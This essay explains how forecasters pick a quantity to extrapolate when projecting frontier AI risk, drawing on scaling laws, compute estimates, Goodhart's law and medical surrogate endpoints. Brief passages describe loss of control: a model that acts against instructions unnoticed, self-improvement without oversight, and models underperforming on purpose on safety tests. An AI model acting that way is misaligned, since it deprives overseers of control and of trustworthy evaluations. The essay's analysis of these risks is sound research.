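# Choosing which variable to extrapolate when projecting frontier AI risk

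## What is projected, and the five quantities used to project it

Projecting the risk from frontier AI means estimating when the most capable AI systems could cause a given serious harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time; at the end of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are both frontier models. Nobody can measure the risk directly, so forecasters use *trend extrapolation*, which means fitting a trend to past values of something they can measure and extending it into the future. They mostly apply it to five quantities: how many parameters a model has, how much computation went into training it, how it scores on standard tests, how long a task it can finish, and how widely people use it.

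The choice matters because different curves can give different dates for the same event. For example, we might want to project when a harm that AI companies themselves worry about could occur: a company hands its research over to its own models, each generation builds the next, and the people in charge can no longer follow or stop what happens. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

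The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes forecasts of this kind, estimates when AI will reach an intermediate milestone called the "Automated Coder". This is an AI that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using for coding. At first the group extended a single curve, the length of the coding tasks that models can finish. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two candidates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, company revenue and "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up the companies' own engineers. They noted that forecasters who disagree about the shape of the task-length curve can reach very different predictions.

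The projected date can move a good deal even when the curve stays the same. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. Kokotajlo had decided that task length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that a model would need to be able to finish only one year's work, not the three years' work required in the earlier forecast. In November the group revised its outlook using a different measurement, an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group,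 had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

### Carrying a curve forward

Many of the quantities in this field grow by a roughly constant factor each year. On an ordinary chart, such growth looks nearly flat for years and then rises steeply. On a *logarithmic scale*, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the gap from 1 to 10 is as wide as the gap from 10 to 100. Steady multiplication therefore appears as a straight line, which a forecaster can extend. Forecasters describe the line's steepness by either the growth factor per year or the *doubling time*, the time the quantity takes to double.

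If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, its doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. This gives a doubling time of about 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.519, or just under 7 months.

Suppose a forecaster decides that the danger begins when a model has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a human expert a working year, or about 2,000 hours. In November 2026 the best models managed tasks of about 40 hours, a working week. The threshold is 50 times that, or 5.6 doublings away. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's old estimate as one doubling every 7 months, and at that pace models would reach the threshold in early 2030. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives METR's latest figure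 as 3.6 months, which would move the date to the summer of 2028.

Suppose instead that the forecaster tracks training compute and thinks the danger will arrive when it has grown a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that training compute was doubling about every five months, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). At that rate, ten doublings would take about 50 months, which puts the date in early 2031. Both thresholds are arbitrary, but a real forecaster has to choose one too, and the choice can shift the date as much as the growth rate does.

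Projections also depend on how much past data is fitted. In January 2026, Cotra forecast how long a software task the best model would manage by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The best model at the time could complete five-hour tasks about half the time. Extending the trend from 2019 through 2025 gave somewhat less than 20 hours. The most recent models seemed to be improving faster, so Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, and by November the record was near 40 hours.

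### The five quantities

Parameter count and training compute are *inputs*. They describe what a company put into a model, and the company knows them before anyone has tested the model.

The *parameter count* is how many adjustable numbers a model contains. Training changes these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's output. Current models have billions or trillions of parameters, and the count usually comes from the developer. OpenAI reported 175 billion for GPT-3 in 2020. Anyone can count the parameters of an *open-weight* model, one the developer has released for download. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose the count for their leading models, so we have only outside guesses for the frontier models of late 2026.

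*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Companies seldom publish this number, so most public figures are estimates, many of them from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps databases of AI models and hardware. A rare developer statement for late 2026 appears in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which quotes Anthropic as writing that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic was describing most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. Emberson's figure for the world's chips differs from training compute because those chips also run finished models for customers.

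Benchmark scores and task horizon are *measured performance*. Someone has to run the finished model on tasks and mark the results.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, consists of 50 research-level mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned and Epoch AI assembled with professors and postgraduates. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and outside groups run their own tests. A *capability index* combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The best known is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and needs at least four scores for each model. Its points have no meaning outside the scale, like chess ratings. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026,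 in *The Epoch Brief*). The previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Scores have climbed faster since late 2024, when developers began to release models that reason through a problem before answering.

The *task horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and publishes the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the humans needed. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon, and METR also gives an 80% horizon. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is the time human experts need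 for the task, not how long the model can work by itself, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The newest measurements come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 2026. The working week and the 3.6-month doubling time in the arithmetic above are Faisal's figures from that update.

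*Deployment breadth* measures *exposure*. It covers how many people, organisations and systems use a model, and what the model can access there, such as a company's source code or a customer's email. It has no single unit. One can count users (which EU documents call "reach"), paying customers, or *agents*, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision. Companies announce their own user numbers, and Epoch AI publishes polls and usage data. In October 2026, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily AI use had more than doubled, and gave Epoch AI's estimate of how many agents could soon exist, which is nearly two billion at the upper bound if they run on cheap models. Use inside the company that built a model also counts as deployment, and it matters most for the harm described at the start, where a company's own models take over its research.

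### Capability and risk

Inputs and measured performance are evidence about *capability*, which is what a system can do. *Risk* is how likely a harm is and how large it would be. It depends on capability, but also on who has the system, what it can access and how well its possible victims have defended themselves. Capability and risk often rise together, but either can change without the other.

An experiment Epoch AI ran in 2026 shows risk rising without any improvement in the most capable models. After a software maker publishes a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs, then attack users who haven't yet received the fix. This used to take a lot of time and skill, or special access to a frontier model with advanced hacking ability. Bogaart and colleagues describe how GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, did it without human help to six recent versions of the Firefox browser,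 for about $1,000 each. The test was offline, and the same approach failed on Google's Chrome. Still, Firefox has over 200 million users, and anyone can download GLM 5.3, so far more people could now attempt the attack.

An example in the other direction comes from Epoch AI, which looked at whether better hacking models were affecting ordinary people's lives. Stewart linked to the resulting data in October, under a title that describes cyber incidents as flat since Claude Fable 5 came out. So capability had increased without a rise in the number of incidents. This is weaker evidence than the Firefox test because incidents are harm already done, and the risk of a future attack can grow for some time before the count rises.

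Forecasts of when AI will be able to do human work are decades earlier than forecasts of when it will actually do that work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, until 2116. Rephrasing a question about the same milestone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, so wording explains some of the 69-year gap but leaves most of it unexplained.

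### Who makes the projections and who relies on them

Epoch AI collects the data and extrapolates from it. For a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, it extrapolated trends in computing power, electricity and training data to 2030 and worked out what they would mean for performance in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. METR mainly measures, though according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers has also published a model of when AI research will be almost fully automated. The AI Futures Project builds full forecasts with dates and probabilities. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models, which gives forecasters more data points to fit.

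The companies have begun to publish their own curves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan released Anthropic's in response in December. Pachocki suggested that each company could set limits partly in terms of loss and not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

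Some of the people who rely on this work spend public money or write rules. Epoch AI (2026) lists consultations with the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, and briefings for members of the US Congress. In the same document, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, says that its grant analysis often draws on Epoch AI's reports. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind describes using the method behind the capability index to understand the company's internal models. METR's chart of task horizons is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

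Forecasters also rely heavily on one another's data and models. The AI Futures Project takes task horizons from METR and has used Epoch AI's index to estimate how fast AI software is improving. The METR researcher's model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's. Two of these projections may therefore agree because they rely on the same measurements. Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacks independent validation of its influential models and has few forecasts old enough to check against events.

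Laws and company commitments attach duties to some of these measurements. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for the pace of progress itself. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a company reaches this threshold when capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in its autumn filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report on the company, Cotra thought Anthropic already had.

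## Naming the danger and deciding what a variable must do

A forecaster has to choose a danger before choosing a variable to extrapolate, because people use "AI risk" to mean different dangers. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of AI progress, for example, suits the danger of a company losing control of research that its own models carry out, but it would give no warning of a terrorist using last year's model to grow a virus. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess four dangers, which *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) lists as hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The list omits diffuse social harm, such as AI putting large numbers of people out of work.

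### From the model to the harm

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each danger as a hazard (usually something a model can do), an event and a consequence. For deliberate attacks, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn a similar idea into arithmetic:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

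They split the chance of success further, into the steps an attack has to get through. AI can raise any of the four numbers. Murray and colleagues object that AI companies' safety frameworks set limits only on capability, not on risk.

Four dangers can be written out in this way, from a skill in the model to the harm at the end:

| Danger | The model has the skill | Someone uses it | The act succeeds | The harm follows |
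|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | It gives correct advice on making a dangerous virus | A person who wants to cause an outbreak gets access | That person makes the virus in a lab and releases it | An epidemic spreads and people die |
| Hacking | It finds flaws in software and writes attacks | Criminals or states run it against many targets | An attack gets past a target's defences | Services fail and victims lose money |
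| Loss of control | It does long stretches of AI research alone | Its developer hands over research, along with access to code and computers | It acts against instructions, and staff fail to notice or cannot stop it | Anything from costly damage to human extinction |
| Diffuse social harm | It does work that employers now pay people for | Businesses throughout the economy adopt it | Employers need far fewer people | People lose their income and their say in how society runs |
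| *Variable that measures this step* | Benchmark scores, task horizon | Deployment breadth | None of the five | None of the five |

Parameter count and training compute come before the first step, and they bear on the harm mainly by giving the model its skill.

The same variable can mean different things for different dangers. Deployment breadth, measured as a count of users, is nearly useless for projecting the risk from biological weapons, because almost all users are harmless and a single one could be enough. It is more useful for hacking, because every extra attacker adds attempts. A hacking attack can also take place entirely on computers, with no lab work, so a test of hacking skill is closer to a real attack than a test of biological knowledge is.

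Loss of control can happen without an attacker. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the setting in which a company uses a model, what the model can reach there and what it has permission to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the likelihood and severity of this danger depend heavily on where and how companies deploy their systems. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of it. Vanschoren lists METR's task horizon as a benchmark for loss of control, but it measures only the model's skill. None of the five variables measures whether a model would act against its instructions, or whether anyone would notice.

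Diffuse harm has no single event to forecast. Chin compares it to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another helped wipe almost $1 trillion off US shares in under half an hour, before prices recovered. Traders had spent years handing their work to these algorithms. Testing any one algorithm alone would have revealed little, so the spread of automated trading would have been the better variable to track. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

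### The factor left out

Since no variable covers a whole row of the table, anyone who extrapolates just one of them is leaving something out. Suppose that harm *H* depends on the variable *V* that a forecaster tracks and on another factor *Z* that the forecaster ignores:

H = k × V^a × Z^b

Here *k* is a constant, and the exponent *a* is how strongly harm responds to *V*. If *a* is 2, doubling *V* quadruples the harm. The attack formula above has this shape, with every exponent equal to 1. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

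log H = log k + a × log V + b × log Z

The growth rate of a quantity is the slope of its (natural) logarithm over time, and *k* does not grow, so:

growth rate of H = a × growth rate of V + b × growth rate of Z

A forecaster who extends *V* alone drops the last term. This does no damage if *Z* stays constant or keeps moving with *V*. If *Z* = c × V^m, for example, then H = k × c^b × V^(a + bm), and a fit to past data will pick up the combined exponent even if the forecaster doesn't know about *Z*. The projection goes wrong when the relation between *Z* and *V* changes.

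Suppose, with invented numbers, that *V* is the hacking skill of the best models, *Z* is the number of criminals who can get hold of one, and *a* and *b* are both 1. For five years *V* and *Z* both double every year, so harm quadruples every year. A forecaster with data only on skill and harm will conclude that *a* is 2. If companies then restrict access, so that *Z* stops growing while *V* keeps doubling, harm will rise 8-fold over the next three years, but the forecaster will expect it to rise 64-fold. If a company instead lets anyone download such a model and *Z* grows tenfold in a year, harm will rise 20-fold that year, but the forecaster will expect it to rise 4-fold. The forecaster could not have detected the error from the five years of data, because *a* = 2 with no *Z* fits them exactly as well as the true relationship does.

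Real relations are also less smooth than this formula. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that a model's capabilities can jump, or at least appear to, while its prediction error falls smoothly. If AI speeds up AI research, the growth rate of *V* can also rise as *V* rises, because more skilled models help build their successors. A straight-line projection on a logarithmic chart will then be too low.

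### What medicine learned about substitutes

Doctors face much the same problem when they test a drug. Waiting to see who dies can take years, so they often measure something they can observe sooner, called a *surrogate endpoint*. In the 1980s, one surrogate was extra heartbeats after a heart attack. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that a heart attack often leaves the heart prone to beating too early, and that these extra beats can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm, so drugs that suppressed them were expected to save lives.

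The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. The researchers randomly assigned 1,498 patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, 755 to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. After ten months on average, Journal Watch reports, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 on the placebo (3.5%) had died. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. The trial dropped both drugs in 1989. Its continuation with a third drug also ended early because of higher mortality, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

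Extra heartbeats were a warning sign, but suppressing them with these drugs made patients more likely to die. The statisticians Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make," a line that *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls famous. They meant that a measure can predict an outcome without being a reliable substitute for it.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice published a stricter test. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* gives it as four conditions:

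1. The treatment improves the real outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the real outcome go together.
4. Once we account for the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the real outcome.

For CAST, the last condition would be:

P(death | extra beats, drug) = P(death | extra beats)

It failed, since patients on the drugs had fewer extra beats but more deaths. The drugs must have affected survival in some other way that the investigators could not identify.

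For AI, the counterpart of the drug is any change in how companies build or release models, such as a new training method or a decision to let people download a model. A variable meets the fourth condition if, once we know its value, we learn nothing more about the harm from hearing about the change. In the earlier notation, the change may affect *H* only through *V*. Benchmark scores fail this condition because letting people download a model increases the number of possible attackers without changing the model's score.

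No AI variable is likely to meet Prentice's standard completely. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic even for medicine. Testing a variable against it is still a good way to find out what the variable misses. A sound result can also be applied too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's findings to heart patients quite unlike the ones the trial enrolled. Similarly, evidence that a variable tracks hacking is little evidence that it tracks biological weapons.

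At least one large randomised trial in AI has compared a surrogate with something close to the real outcome. In 2025 the leading models outscored experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models would help beginners in a real lab. For eight weeks, 153 people with little lab experience worked alone on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

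The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%. Pooling all tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because only nine people finished, the trial could not rule out a modest benefit, though a very large one looks unlikely. High benchmark scores had been a poor predictor of what beginners could do in the lab.

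That finding may already be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. So the gap between benchmark and lab results was partly due to flaws in the models, and a forecaster cannot assume it will stay as wide as it was in 2025.

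### When people aim at the measure

Nobody in CAST was trying to cheat, but a measure can get even worse once people have a reason to push it up or down. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The familiar version of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

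Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

- *Regressional.* The measure equals the goal plus random noise, so picking the highest score also picks lucky noise. If the noise varies as much as the goal does, and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of a top scorer's lead is luck.
- *Extremal.* The measure and the goal are related in one way over the range that people have observed and in another way beyond it. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
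- *Causal.* Someone acts on the measure and breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher who raises everyone's grades has not taught anybody anything.
- *Adversarial.* Other people, with aims of their own, respond to the measure. Vanschoren warns that developers could game a safety test, or have a model underperform on purpose.

The extremal form of Goodhart's law matters most for projection, because extrapolating means leaving the observed range. It can occur even when everyone is honest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that it is harder to anticipate than the regressional form, since a system's behaviour may change sharply as it grows.

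El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing a measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it makes things worse. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. If such gaps are common enough, pushing the measure can be harmful. Small errors in the ordinary range are therefore poor evidence that a variable will be safe to rely on at extreme values.

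### A checklist, and a case where it pulls two ways

A variable worth extrapolating should meet six requirements:

1. *It has a causal link to the harm.* It measures a step on the way there, and not something that has merely risen at the same time.
2. *We know it before the harm happens*, and early enough to do something. A count of victims has a perfect link to the harm and fails here.
3. *Outsiders can measure it*, or at least check the company's figure.
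4. *It is continuous over time.* A trend needs the same measurement repeated for years, and a benchmark stops providing one when every leading model scores near 100%.
5. *It is hard to game.* Moving the number should require really changing the danger.
6. *It covers the systems that matter*, including models that companies use only internally and specialised ones. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for biology generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models, so a cutoff designed for the latter would miss them.

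These requirements can conflict. Heim and Koessler observe that the easier a quantity is to measure, the further it often is from the risk. A government that wants to know when AI will enable beginners to make biological weapons could track training compute, which a company can estimate before training begins and a cloud provider can confirm without seeing the model. But three causal links separate compute from risk. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean more skill, and more skill tends to mean more risk. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) and their errors were independent, compute would correlate with risk at only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

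The government could instead rely on trials like the one Hong and colleagues ran, which measure something much closer to the harm. But that trial took eight weeks in a fully equipped lab, and its results appeared about six months after it ended, when newer models were already out. A few such trials also don't provide enough data points to show a trend.

Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter to pick out which models deserve a closer look, then choose precautions based on tests of what those models can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. A forecaster can similarly extrapolate the variable that has a long record and use trials to estimate how much danger a given value of it now represents. If the two conflict, the trial should usually count for more, provided it is recent and large enough,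 because it measures whether people can actually do the dangerous thing. The government would have to keep repeating the trial as models improve.

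## Parameter count and training compute

Forecasters have already dropped parameter count, one of the five quantities, though in 2020 it looked like the best of them. That year Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that prediction error fell smoothly as they increased model size, training text or compute. These regularities became known as *scaling laws*. They implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only about 1.8 times as much text.

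Developers followed this advice and built larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, followed by DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion in 2021 and Google's PaLM with 540 billion in 2022.

Also in 2022, a DeepMind team showed that such models were too big for the amount of text they had learned from. A developer with more compute should increase size and text in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 *tokens* per parameter. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, usually a word or part of one.) The team tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, for about the same cost as Gopher. A standard formula gives the cost:

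training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the 6 in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For the two DeepMind models this gives:

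- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used only about 17% more training compute, yet it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, against Gopher's 60%. Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter and Chinchilla on 20, a change that a forecaster looking only at parameter count could not have seen. Parameter count had been a useful measure only while developers trained their models in much the same way.

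Parameter count has also become ambiguous because of *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many blocks but pass each token through only a few of them. The total count covers every block, but the formula needs the *active* count, which covers only the blocks a token uses. According to the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead*, Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, of which about 30 billion are active, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. With the active count, the formula gives 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total count would give 9 × 10²⁵, more than 30 times too much.

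Parameter count still predicts what a model needs to run. The number of active parameters determines the arithmetic per token, and so most of the running cost. The total number determines the memory required. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2 takes up about a terabyte, which requires at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Although parameter count is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, it helps estimate who could misuse a dangerous model, because anyone who downloads or steals it needs the hardware to run it.

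### Estimating training compute, and the case for using it

Training compute survived the Chinchilla result because it takes in both size and text. The formula above is one way to estimate it. The other starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. By the first formula, the training run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips usually achieve between 20% and 60% of their peak speed in training, and at 40% this cluster would have needed about 67 days, a normal length for a large run. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both, and the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

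Estimates are much less precise when a developer discloses little. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on comments from Anthropic that suggested a training cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. The true figure could be from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Over several years, errors of that size matter less than the growth. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Its 90% range is fourfold to sixfold a year, so three more years of the trend would multiply compute by 64 to 216. It lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The trend may not last. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another forum post, projects that the leading model of 2031 will have only 11 times as much pre-training compute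 as that of 2028.

Compute's main advantage for forecasters is that it is known early. Erben and colleagues estimate that a company can typically tell whether a model will pass a given amount of compute one to three weeks before the main training run begins. A FLOP is also the same unit at every company and in every year, which is not true of any benchmark score. Compute also costs money, so only a few organisations can afford a training run the size of Grok 4's, which cost around $500 million.

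Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A developer who cuts it will generally get a weaker model if the design and training method stay the same, but those change all the time. Erben and colleagues point out that compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks better than its performance on any one of them. This is a serious drawback when projecting a particular danger, such as help with making a virus, because the danger depends on a few skills and not on the average.

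### Algorithmic progress

Researchers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls every year. This is *algorithmic progress*. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

If *g* is 3, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take 10²⁵ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, three years later. A forecaster who had set the danger threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP would miss the later model, even though it would be equally capable.

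*Effective compute* corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain since a base year. If training compute grows fivefold a year and *g* is 3, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. The correction moves dates by years. A thousandfold increase takes about 4.3 years in raw compute, but in effective compute it takes about 2.6 years if *g* is 3 and 1.8 years if *g* is 10.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score. After restricting the data to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it arrives at about 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* records that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model to many benchmarks at once, and checks the result by looking for newer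 models that match older ones with less compute. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It fits a line to the cheapest models at each capability level and averages the slopes. Anson Ho reviewed most of this work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and gave a best guess of 10.

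| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | 3× | not given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Ho | Judgement after reviewing the evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Overall guess; one weighting of the fitted lines gives 60× | 20× | 2× to 200× |

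Part of the disagreement comes from having data on too few models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, every year. Ho uses this example to warn against fitting trends to a handful of models.

Ho's range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year is too wide for a projection of any length. At the low end, matching a 10²⁵ FLOP model three years later would take 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would still require a well-funded company. At the high end, it would take 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one Nvidia A100 chip could perform in about three days at full speed. That is so implausible that the high end can hardly hold for three years in a row, but even a 10-fold yearly gain would cut the requirement a thousandfold over that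 period.

It is also unclear whether the efficiency gain would continue if training runs stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from Chinchilla's new balance between model size and amount of training text. On this view, much of the seemingly steady progress comes from two inventions whose benefit increases as training runs grow. If so, a forecaster could not multiply a fivefold growth in compute by a separate efficiency gain of 3 or 10, because slower growth in compute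 would also lower the gain.

The experiments behind that result used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the largest figure extrapolates the curve by five orders of magnitude. Ho thinks better data also explains a good deal of the progress. Models improved considerably in the year before Ho wrote, without much growth in training compute, and inventions that help only at larger scale cannot easily explain that.

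### Capability from outside the main training run

A forecaster could account for algorithmic progress by adjusting the compute figure every year. It is harder to adjust for capability that comes from sources the figure counts badly or not at all. Until recently, nearly all training compute went into *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only that stage, because the fine-tuning afterwards usually added about 1% more compute. DeepSeek then put about 20% of the compute for its R1 model into later stages. In 2025, xAI reportedly trained Grok 4 with about as much compute for *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful answers, as for pre-training.

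In *reasoning training*, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model work through a problem before it answers. In an essay written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 at its high setting scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. According to Epoch AI, using the same compute for more pre-training would barely have changed the scores. Part of the gain came from the extra compute o1 uses on each answer.

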